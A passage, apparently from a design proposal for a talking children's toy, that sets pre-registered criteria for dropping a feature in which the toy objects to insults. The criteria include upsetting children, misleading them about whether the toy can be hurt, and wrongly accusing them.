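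Some children will be fond of the toy by the end of the study. The researchers could tell them early on that the talking part is only a loan, then remove the electronics at the end and let the children keep the toy animal.

### Results that should end the feature

The maker should write down what would count as failure before seeing any results, because a team that has spent a year on a feature will be tempted to explain away bad results.

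Makers should remove a display of discomfort if it upsets more children than the rule does, leaves more of them believing that they can hurt the toy, or makes them slower to leave. Any one of these is reason enough, even if the display also reduces insults. A maker can accept a few more insults to a plush rabbit, because the children gain nothing from protecting it.

The rule needs less evidence to justify it because it makes no false claim, but designers should still drop it if children insult the toy more in order to hear it, or treat the other child worse in the game afterwards. If the rule has no effect, a short neutral reply is better because a toy that doesn't object can't wrongly accuse a child.

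Poor results in the home trial could outweigh a good result in the experiment, because the experiment's hidden operator hears far better than the toy will. If checks of the recordings show that at least half of the toy's objections were mistakes, the maker should remove the feature until the detector improves. The maker should also check each child's results and remove the feature if it keeps correcting children who are rarely rude.
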